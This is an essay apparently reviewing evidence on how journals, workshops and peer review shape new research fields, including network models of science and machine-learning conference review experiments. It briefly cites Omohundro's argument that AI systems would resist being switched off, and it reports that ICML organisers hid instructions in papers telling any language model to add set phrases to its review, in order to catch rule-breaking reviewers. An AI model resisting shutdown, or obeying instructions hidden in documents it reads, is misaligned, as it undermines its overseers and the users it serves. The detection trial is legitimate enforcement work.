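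*Distill*, which opened in 2017, published unusually clear articles on machine learning with interactive diagrams. Many of the best known were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The editors stopped publishing it in July 2021, saying that they were volunteers and had burned out. They also found it hard to coach authors through long revisions and then judge the same articles impartially. And they had come to think that most authors could publish such articles on their own websites.

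Interpretability research kept growing after *Distill* closed. By 2025 the ILIAD organisers said they generally wanted to avoid reviewing interpretability papers, because good venues already accepted them. *Distill* may have helped the subject when it was small by showing newcomers what good work looked like, but the subject evidently no longer needed it. The editors' reasons for closing the journal are more worrying for other founders, because none involved a shortage of readers or good articles. A small journal that improves its papers as well as selecting them takes a great deal of work from a few people.

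Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When Ben Goertzel and others held a workshop on it in 2006, most AI researchers worked on narrower problems and many regarded the aim as disreputable. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The conference published some work that would have struggled to find a place elsewhere. Its first proceedings included Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which alignment researchers still cite. In it, Omohundro argues that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

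AGI became a central subject in AI in the following decade, but the venues founded for it did not become central to the field. The companies that set out to build AGI recruited mostly from mainstream machine learning and published at its conferences or on their own websites. The AGI journal still publishes only a handful of articles in most years. A venue founded around a neglected aim may end up tied to its founders' methods. The journal's founders had chosen what they considered the right goal, but much of the progress came from large neural networks, which many of them had not favoured.

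### Recruitment, careers and isolation

A venue may affect a field by recruiting people, by helping their careers or by cutting them off from the larger discipline. The evidence for recruitment is strongest for meetings, especially ones that are open to strangers and teach them something, such as the phage course. At the Sunbelt, Wellman taught an introductory workshop to about 40 newcomers a year for over a decade, or at least 400 people. Yet the society had nearly 500 members by 2000, only about 200 more than twenty years earlier. Many of those newcomers must have left, or used the methods without joining, so attendance at a field's meetings is a poor measure of how many people it has gained.

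Careers depend on what employers already recognise. A computer science department can count a FAccT paper because it already counts conference papers, whereas a sociologist may get little credit for one. Recognition can also come without a journal. When the sociologist Nancy Howell came up for tenure, Wellman showed his colleagues the page in Mullins's book that named her as a leading network analyst. He says that there was little doubt about the case, but that seeing her named in print settled it at once. The page served as certification even though Mullins had been a graduate student at Harvard with many of the people he listed, which his readers mostly did not know.

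The cybernetics programmes show that publishing in a new field does not always lead to a career in it. Researchers could publish on cybernetics for decades, but universities did not replace the programmes' founders when they left. This seems to support Frickel and Gross's emphasis on secure posts. A new journal can help researchers get such posts only if hiring committees respect it.

How isolated a field becomes depends on its members' policy as well as its size. At a meeting in the late 1970s, members of Wellman's society agreed to keep publishing in the journals of many disciplines rather than form what he calls an isolated intellectual neighbourhood. They expected this to increase their influence and expose their work to criticism from people with other approaches. The policy seems to have worked, as the field was plainly not confined to its own journal. Kadushin searched a citation index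 for articles on social networks from 2004 and found about 450. The first ten came from ten different journals, and the first from *Social Networks* was 71st, though the order of the results may mean little.

Such a policy scatters articles over many journals, which makes them hard to find. Wellman's student helpers spent more than half their time gathering abstracts for the newsletter. Wellman also worried in 2000 that the work had not produced enough integrated theory, and it did not reach many of the physicists who later took up networks. The American Society for Cybernetics took the opposite course when it narrowed its scope in 1987, and it lost most of its members. Diana Crane's warning that a school with its own journal can escape outside criticism therefore applies less to a journal that its authors treat as one outlet among several.

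### The selection problem

These cases cannot establish how much a venue helps, because groups that fail are rarely documented. A group that meets twice and gives up leaves a few emails and perhaps a dead website. Even the Macy conferences, with their famous guests, left almost no record of the first half of the series. Successful fields nearly always start journals eventually, because they have plenty of papers to publish and publishers want to sell them. Someone who studies only successful fields will therefore find a journal in almost every one, whether or not the journals helped.

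Comparing groups that have a journal with groups that don't can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 new groups form, of which 20 will prosper and 80 will not, whether or not they start a journal. Of the 20, 18 start a journal because they have grown large enough to need one. Of the 80, 20 start one in the hope that it will help. Among the 38 groups with a journal, 18 prosper (47%). Among the 62 without one, two prosper (3%). Journals appear to make success about fifteen times as likely, although in this example they have no effect.

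Adding a few failures, such as memetics, helps only a little, because failed fields that people remember are not typical. Memetics is famous because Dawkins's book was famous. Many of the surviving accounts also come from founders. Wellman is candid about what went wrong, but he naturally remembers his own part best.

A better study would begin with a list of groups made before their outcomes were known. Frickel has suggested something similar, modelled on research that codes decades of newspaper reports of protests. He would like to track when intellectual movements emerge and decline across many disciplines and periods, perhaps using publication data to identify them. He told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he had not yet worked out how to do this systematically.

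Workshops at machine-learning conferences are a more manageable set to study. Organisers propose new ones every year, and the conferences reject many of them. A researcher could follow the narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected proposals, which should be similar in quality, for ten years. The number of first-time authors who publish on the topic again would measure recruitment, and the jobs they get would measure careers. The share of citations from outside the group would give some idea of isolation. Some rejected organisers would hold their workshop elsewhere, so the study would tend to understate the effect of meeting. The conferences would also have to release records they normally keep private.

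Accidental cancellations can also help researchers separate the effect of a meeting from the growth of its subject. In 2012 a hurricane forced American political scientists to cancel their annual conference a day before it was due to start. Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin later compared pairs of people who had been due to attend with similar pairs from a conference that went ahead, and concluded that the cancellation had reduced later collaboration. The pandemic stopped nearly all scientific travel, and Collins et al. (2023) followed two groups of physicists, one working on gravitational waves and the other on photonics, through its first six months. Established scientists can rely for a while on existing friendships, but a new field has few of those, so losing its first workshop might matter much more than either of these interruptions suggests.

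## Mathematical models of communication among researchers

Accidents such as the 2012 hurricane are rare, and the history of a field happens only once. A modeller can give the same simulated scientists the same problem thousands of times and change only who hears from whom, so any difference in the results must come from the network. But simulated scientists are much simpler than real ones, so the results depend heavily on what the modeller left out.

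### Zollman's model

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, took a model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and applied it to science. A group of medical researchers already knows how well an old treatment works. A new one might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. The simulation then repeats four steps:

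1. Each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better, which is the new one if her belief is above 0.5.
2. She observes how well it works.
3. She tells her neighbours in the network her result and hears theirs.
4. She revises her belief in the light of all these results, using Bayes' rule.

Suppose she believes with probability p that the new treatment is better, and the results she has seen have probability a if it is better and b if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, her new belief is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). The arithmetic is easier with odds, p / (1 − p), because each set of results multiplies them by its own a/b.

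If every researcher's belief that the new treatment is better falls below 0.5, they all go back to the old one. Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so they never try the new one again, even if it is better.

### An unlucky start

Zollman illustrates this with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better. Only C and D try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

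D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. If all four researchers share their results, she counts both disappointing results and her odds fall to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, a belief of 0.46. She and everyone else then give up on the new treatment.

Now suppose the same four people stand in a line, in the order C, A, B, D, and hear only from the people next to them. D's only neighbour is B, who used the old treatment and has nothing to report about the new one. D's odds fall to 1.29, a belief of 0.56, so she keeps using the new treatment.

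| Researcher | Belief at the start | After one round, all in contact | After one round, in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

This much bad luck is fairly common, since C and D will both get bad results 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The fully connected group cannot recover from it, and the line might not either. One more bad result would make D give up, and if nobody ever joined her, she would have only a one in three chance of never giving up. But each good result multiplies the odds by 1.5, so two in a row would raise B's belief to 0.59, and B would start testing the treatment too.

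Zollman compared three networks, running each 10,000 times for several group sizes. In a ring, each researcher communicates with two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one member also communicates with everyone. In a complete network, everyone communicates with everyone else. At every size, researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Density, the share of possible links that exist, best predicted success. Sparser groups were generally slower but more often right, because a run of unlucky results reached fewer people at once.

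### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the two treatments almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Each researcher made 1,000 attempts a round and had to decide whether the new treatment's true rate was 50.1% or 49.9%. Early results are often misleading because these rates produce 501 or 499 successes on average, while chance typically moves the total by about 16.

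When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better treatment's success rate to 51%, the ring's advantage over the complete network in a group of ten shrank to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups and more attempts per round also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. If a round took a month, the complete network would need less than two years and the ring about 165.

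They never found the complete network more accurate in this model, so the effect Zollman found becomes negligible on easier problems but does not reverse. It matters when a group is small, has little data and is comparing approaches of similar quality. A new field may well be in that position. But nobody has measured these quantities for a real field, and the model is too simple for anyone to be confident that they would mean the same thing in one.

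Sharing less data would also be an odd response to having too little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some members could stubbornly keep testing the approach that looks worse, or that the group could require more evidence before anyone drops an approach. With either remedy, everyone still sees all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, complete networks outperform rings.

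### David's model of an invisible college

*Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, by the economist Paul David (1997), models researchers who are influenced by each other's opinions, whereas Zollman's researchers exchange evidence and judge it for themselves. David's invisible college consists of small, overlapping circles of colleagues, so news can pass between them. All members have the same number of contacts, and these contacts never change. Each member either accepts or rejects a scientific claim. At random moments, she polls her contacts and accepts the claim with a probability equal to the share of them who accept it. This is equivalent to copying the opinion of one contact chosen at random, and probability theorists call it the voter model.

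David justifies this behaviour by appealing to reputation. In his ranking, the best outcome is to be right when your colleagues are wrong, followed by being right along with them, being wrong along with them, and being wrong alone. Suppose these are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 points. If two-thirds of a researcher's contacts accept a claim, and she treats this as the probability that the whole field eventually will, then agreeing with them is worth 5 points on average and disagreeing 3.3, so she conforms even though being right alone would earn her the most points.

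Members also need a reason to share their findings. If two researchers have each solved half of a problem, and only the first to publish the whole solution gets credit, each does better by keeping quiet if they will never deal with each other again. Sharing is the better choice if they expect to meet for years and can exclude anyone who cheats. David adds that a small group can trace leaks more easily, which may help explain why Price's invisible colleges were small.

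In a finite network of this kind, everyone eventually agrees, and after that nobody changes their mind. The probability that the group ends up accepting a claim equals the share of members who accepted it at the start, so if 30 of 100 members accept a true claim at first, the group will end up rejecting it 70% of the time. David argues that, over the long run, observations keep conflicting with false beliefs, which creates dissenters whose doubts may spread. That is plausible, but it is an assumption he adds to the formal model.

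Members take longer to agree if they are less willing to share or listen. They may never agree if newcomers with random opinions join faster than existing members compare their views, which could well happen in a young, fast-growing field.

David then considered members who never pass anything on. Below a critical level of openness, ideas stay in isolated patches of the network and the group cannot reach a consensus. On a very large square grid, where everyone has four contacts, a message can spread without limit only if more than about 59% of members pass messages on. If every member passes messages on but some links fail, the message can still spread without limit when just over half of the links work. Secretive members therefore do more damage than the same proportion of failed links. A field may not realise that it has too many secretive members until ideas have stopped spreading.

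David used this to defend two norms that the sociologist Robert Merton had described. Disclosure, the norm that scientists should publish what they find, keeps a field above the critical level. Universalism, the norm that they should judge claims regardless of who makes them, lets in a wider range of people, among whom minority views can survive longer. However, openness in this model helps a group agree without making it more likely to be right, which weakens the case for disclosure.

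### Closed groups and brokers

Links in real research networks are less evenly spread than in a ring or a grid. In *Communities, knowledge creation, and information diffusion*, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2009) used a program to sort 40,421 condensed matter physicists into communities whose members mostly wrote papers with each other. It found 1,032 communities, averaging about 39 people. Such a program finds communities even where there are none, so they shuffled the links at random and ran it again. On a standard measure of how far links fall inside communities, which has a maximum of 1, the real network scored 0.73 and the shuffled one 0.28.

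Sociologists disagree about which position in such a network is best for a researcher. In a closed group, where a person's contacts also know each other, people trust one another and share things they would not tell a stranger. A broker links people who are not otherwise in contact, often through weak ties, and can combine what they know.

In a study of British business and management researchers that Lambiotte and Panzarasa describe, researchers whose collaborators shared their speciality were cited more if those collaborators also worked with each other. Researchers whose collaborators came from different specialities were cited more if they were the link between those collaborators. This suggests that a field benefits from having its own meetings as long as some members also work with outsiders. However, well-known researchers receive more invitations from other fields, so their citations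 may have led to the collaborations rather than the reverse.

Lambiotte and Panzarasa also warn against assuming that ideas spread like diseases. One contact can be enough to catch a disease, but a researcher may need to hear about an unfamiliar idea from several colleagues before taking it up. In that case, a closed group can help an idea get started, while links to distant strangers may do little to spread it. They share Zollman's worry that a group may settle on a few popular ideas if these spread too fast.

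### Experiments with groups of people

The experiment in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) is probably the closest to real research. Each of its 180 participants, who had training in statistics, chose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable or copy somebody else's model. Each of the eight trials used a different problem and had two groups, usually of ten people. In one group everyone saw everyone else's work, and in the other each person saw the work of four neighbours.

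After the first round, the average model was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse groups had found the better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. If the two layouts were equally good, the chance that one would do better in all eight trials would be less than 1%. People in both kinds of group experimented equally often, but those in the sparse groups started from more varied models because they had not all copied the same early success.

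This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate among skilled people under favorable conditions. Participants could not discuss anything, and the software undid any change that made their model worse. To keep the amount of reading equal, Brackbill and Centola showed the fully connected groups only the top four models. Those groups were therefore more like readers of a forum that puts its highest-rated posts first than like researchers who read everything.

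Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the most valuable spot. The groups in which information travelled fastest did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour slower ones. Differences in how people copy each other might explain such conflicting results. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of this research, reports that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule spreads solutions quickly and the other spreads them slowly. A well-connected group, for instance, does better when its members copy the majority rather than the top scorer.

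Fast communication helps when a group only has to pool what its members already know. David describes a 1955 experiment in which Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon dealt out cards and asked each group to find its strongest poker hand. Groups that worked through one central person did best, and groups arranged in a ring did worst.

People in dense networks may also count the same evidence twice. In Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He's *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), 40 people guessed an answer one after another, each using a private clue and some of the earlier guesses. Many of those guesses were based on the same few clues, but participants seem to have treated them as independent. The last few people gained about twice as much from other people's guesses in sparse networks as in dense ones, although average accuracy across all 40 did not differ significantly.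 Zollman's simulated researchers could not make this mistake because they shared results rather than conclusions.

The timing of contact may matter more than the number of links when choosing between a workshop and a forum. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) summarises a finding by Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer that groups in intermittent contact could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks let people explore on their own again. An annual meeting gives researchers such breaks, whereas a forum they read every day does not. The finding comes from an experiment with a single short task, however, so it is only weak evidence about how often a field should meet.

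### Models and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of these models allow people to copy a colleague's solution but not to work on a new one together. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated people could do both. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when people mostly collaborated. People working alone often did better than groups that only copied. If this holds for real researchers, the best network depends on whether they mostly copy or collaborate, and bringing everyone together is less of a concern at a venue that leads to joint work.

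*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates researchers comparing two theories of burning. In the older theory, a substance called phlogiston escapes, so a burnt solid should get lighter. In the newer one, the solid combines with oxygen, so it should get heavier. Both theories predict that the solid takes up gas. Eight researchers mainly measured the gas, and eight mainly measured the weight, which rose. When the two groups shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the weight group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

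Sharing opinions helped here because the people with the decisive evidence were also confident. If the other group had been more confident, sharing opinions could have spread that group's mistake. The result still suggests that review articles and workshop conversations can be useful, since researchers use them to say which theory they believe as well as what they have measured.

Experimenters can now also vary the network in teams of AI agents. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents 100 problems of finding a formula to fit data. In one arrangement, a ring, each agent read only the latest proposal from the agent before it. On 75 of the problems, the ring teams did worse than five agents working separately. Their average error was about twice as large, though the difference was small on most problems. Teams in star-shaped and complete networks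 did not do clearly better or worse than agents working separately.

The ring also produced the least variety, with a median of two distinct types of formula per problem, against seven in the complete network and 8.5 when the agents worked separately. In Zollman's model a ring preserves variety, but evidently networks with few links do not always do so. Perhaps each agent stayed close to the one proposal it had seen, but Shi and colleagues did not establish the cause. Most of the evidence comes from a small 2024 language model that was poor at the task. A newer model also did worse in a ring, on a smaller set of 41 problems.

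### What carries over to real fields

In Zollman's model, every result carries the same weight, whoever reports it, whereas the surveys of sleep researchers and rural sociologists found a few people at the centre of most contacts. Zollman found that unequal numbers of links made no difference to accuracy once he had allowed for density, but he did not test what happens when people trust one colleague's results more than another's. If they do, a sparse network offers less protection, since a single disappointing report from a famous laboratory could persuade everyone who hears about it.

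The models also leave out tacit knowledge. A simulated researcher who changes her mind can use the new method in the next round, while the laser builders Collins studied needed visits and telephone calls before their lasers worked. Real researchers therefore switch more slowly than simulated ones, which gives a promising method more time to recover from a bad start. But if everyone abandons it, the know-how may disappear too, and the method will be harder to revive than it is in the models.

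A third difference is that Zollman's group has one problem and two ways of tackling it. Most fields have dozens of open problems, and researchers have reasons to spread out even if they all read the same papers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that the credit for being first encourages some scientists to back an approach they think will probably fail, because few others are competing with them. Zollman's researchers never do this, so full communication is probably less dangerous in a field where people want to stand out than it is in his model.

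None of these models includes an editor or a referee. Journals and forums both make the network denser by showing everyone the same work. A journal's editors and referees can also ask authors for more data, which is one of the remedies that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, but forums lack this safeguard. A journal might therefore be the safer way to connect a small field, although its editors could also turn away the few people still testing an unpopular approach. The models describe one way the groupthink that critics allege in alignment research could arise, but only evidence about the field itself can show whether it has.

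## Experiments on what peer review adds

What a field loses without formal review depends on what reviewers do. They may catch errors, help authors improve their papers, or rank papers so that outsiders know which to take seriously. The editors who ended the Information Exchange Groups said they worried about errors, while a hiring committee that counts conference papers relies on the ranking. Researchers have run experiments on all three functions, many of them at machine-learning conferences, the main formal alternative for alignment papers.

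### Sending the same papers to two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Suppose each committee had accepted 25% of the papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%, and the reverse is equally likely. They would therefore disagree on 37.5% of papers, and each would reject 75% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed only about 31% less often than this.

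John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, gave a higher estimate in Communications of the ACM, that a second review would reject about 60% of accepted papers. Dividing half the disagreement rate by the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22% gives that figure. The papers in the experiment had a slightly higher acceptance rate, about 25%, and using that rate instead gives roughly half.

Many researchers suspected that review became more arbitrary as NeurIPS grew, so the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report almost the same results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, although annual submissions had increased more than fivefold.

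| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Average acceptance rate | about 25% | 22.7% |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejections expected by chance | 75% | 77.3% |

The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. However, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have added some disagreement.

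The chairs asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. If such decisions count as agreements, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. And for 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees reached opposite conclusions.

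The committees were much worse at picking out the best papers. One chose 29 for a talk or other special attention, and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range can hide a relationship. Citations also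 depend on what is fashionable.

Still, both experiments suggest that acceptance works as a coarse filter. In 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first had rejected. Acceptance is therefore useful information for an outsider who cannot judge the work, although a single rejection is weak evidence about a particular paper.

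### Conferences in 2026

The conferences are now much bigger than in either experiment. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and needed 17,886 reviewers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR 2026 received nearly 20,000, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). AAAI, another large AI conference, received over 30,000 for its 2026 meeting, about twice the previous year's total, and its committee had to grow almost threefold, to more than 28,000 people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

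Organisers find this many reviewers partly by making authors review. ICML requires it of qualified authors, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a 2026 pilot for area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. In the pilot, area chairs cannot see the reviews of their own submissions until they finish their assigned work. Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, worry that newcomers learn to review by copying the reviews they see, so bad habits that spread during rapid growth may be hard to remove later. They support this with a simple mathematical model but have no measurements of reviewers' habits.

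Decisions do not seem to have become much more random, at least up to 2025. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the public scores of 36,113 papers to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR. Huang separated the quality of a paper, on which its reviewers tend to agree, from the noise in individual scores, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025.

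The true rate is probably somewhat higher. With four reviewers per paper, Huang's method gave 21.9%, while the NeurIPS committees' rate in 2021 was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. One reason is that reviewers often move closer to each other's views after reading each other's reports, and the method treats this as agreement about quality. Huang's data also stop before ICLR 2026, when submissions rose by about 70% in a year.

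### Reviews written with language models

Many reviewers now use language models. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

Kim and colleagues tested whether restricting reviewers' use of language models makes a difference. ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and put a random tenth of them under the ban. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

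In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers who were forbidden to use language models said that they had used one anyway. Pangram's software classified only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as the work of a person. The organisers had hidden instructions in the submitted files for any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. They caught 398 reviewers this way who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their papers as a penalty.

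The trial is good evidence that the choice between these two policies made little difference to decisions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of language models themselves, because people in both groups used them. A trial at NeurIPS 2026 should be more informative. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work alone, consult a language model freely, or consult one with structured guidance, and it records what they ask the model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used.

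### Catching errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues tested error detection directly by putting nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sending the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. At the start of the study, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%, and training helped only slightly.

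Several reviewers can find more errors than one. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding an error, at least one would find it 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³). Real groups probably do worse than this because their members tend to miss the same difficult errors. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

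AI reviewers may already be better than human reviewers at finding flaws in papers. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 a paper. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 flaws planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to a language model. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on flaws in how a paper presented its significance (45%).

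These figures are not directly comparable with the *BMJ* results because no human reviewers took the same test. Language models both planted the flaws and judged whether the reviews had found them, and the test did not count false alarms. However, in a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors, on a five-point scale. They also thought that the AI reviews contained more errors of their own and overemphasized minor issues. The respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews came from the AI system, so some of the difference may reflect their attitude to AI.

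Individual reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant, so conventional review is a fairly weak protection against errors. Error checking is also the part of review that a field can now most easily get without a venue. Authors can run an AI check before they post a preprint, although somebody still has to decide which of the problems it flags are real.

### Improving papers

*Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine* (1994), by Steven Goodman and colleagues, compared assessors' scores for 111 medical papers before and after review and editing at that journal. Scores improved on 33 of 34 items. The largest gains were in how authors discussed their studies' limits, how far they generalised, how they reported statistical uncertainty and how strongly they worded their conclusions. The average gain was only 0.23 points on a five-point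 scale, and the journal's editors may have contributed as much to it as the reviewers.

Comparisons of preprints with their published versions also find modest changes. Martin Klein and colleagues (2019) compared the text of thousands of preprints from arXiv and bioRxiv with the journal articles that followed and found very little difference. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues (2020) checked whether biomedical papers reported the details readers need to assess a study. The published versions included about five percentage points more of these details than the preprints. Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022) read 184 pairs of abstracts from early in the pandemic and found changes in the conclusions of 17.2% of those about Covid-19 and 7.2% of the rest. Most of these changes altered the emphasis but not the main finding.

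Such comparisons may understate what review does. They leave out preprints that no journal accepted, which probably have the worst problems, and some authors post a preprint only after revising it in response to another journal's rejection. The comparisons may also overstate the effect of review, since authors might have made some of the changes anyway and there is no control group of authors who revised their papers without reviews.

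At ICLR 2025, organisers tried to improve the reviews themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checked reviews for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent suggestions that only the reviewer and the organisers could see. ICLR reports that the organisers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. The system actually sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, and the reviewers revised 26.6% of these.

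Machine-learning researchers who compared original and revised reviews, without knowing which was which, preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, though reviewers who choose to revise may be more conscientious to begin with. In a fairer comparison, between everyone assigned to feedback and everyone in the control group, authors in the feedback group wrote replies that were 48 words longer, but their papers were no more likely to be accepted. The trial shows that inexpensive feedback can lead some reviewers to write more useful reports, but nobody measured whether the papers improved.

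Of the three jobs, improving papers has the most consistent support, although the average gain is small. The gains Goodman found, in stating limits and avoiding exaggeration, are hard for authors to make alone because they require somebody less attached to the argument.

### Paid, open and post-publication review

Paying reviewers mainly makes them faster. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly gave 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* either six weeks to report, four weeks, or four weeks with $100 for meeting the deadline. The shorter deadline brought reports in much sooner and the money sped them up further, but neither had much effect on the quality of reports or on how many people agreed to review. In a 2025 trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 raised the share of invited reviewers who accepted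 from 48% to 53%. Their reviews arrived about a day earlier and were no better. Some alignment venues pay their reviewers, and these results suggest that the money will reduce delays more than it improves quality. Nobody seems to have tested payments large enough to buy several days of an expert's time.

"Open review" can mean naming the reviewers, publishing their reports or inviting anyone to comment. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues tested the effect of naming reviewers at the *BMJ* in 1999. Reviewers who had to reveal their names to authors wrote reports of about the same quality, but 35% of those asked declined to review, against 23% of those who could stay anonymous. In a later trial the *BMJ* told reviewers that it might put their signed reports online. This did not improve the reports either, and more than half of the people approached refused to take part. A small field has few suitable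 reviewers, so this many refusals may leave it without enough of them.

Open invitations to comment have mostly attracted few comments. In 2006 *Nature* asked authors whether it could put their papers online for public criticism while its usual reviewers read them. Authors agreed for only 71 papers, or 5%. Of these, 33 received no comments, and eight received more than half of the 92 comments. NIH later ran a comment service on its PubMed database, but closed it in 2018 after people had commented on only about 6,000 of 28 million articles. A forum whose members already read and answer each other may do better, but these results add to the worry that many posts never get a proper review.

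### Theoretical and conceptual papers

Almost none of this evidence concerns theoretical or conceptual work, which makes up much of what alignment researchers find hard to publish. The planted errors were in medical and machine-learning papers, and the preprint studies that checked content covered biology and medicine. The NeurIPS experiments included some theory, but the published results do not separate it from the rest. ICML excluded position papers, its closest equivalent to conceptual work, from the trial of language-model policies.

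Conceptual papers may be harder for reviewers to rank because they contain no experiments. If about half of the variation in scores at NeurIPS was subjective, the share could well be larger for arguments about how future AI systems might behave. AI reviewers may also help less with conceptual papers. The most common complaint about the AAAI system was that it judged novelty and significance badly, and reviewers often have to judge conceptual papers mostly on those qualities.

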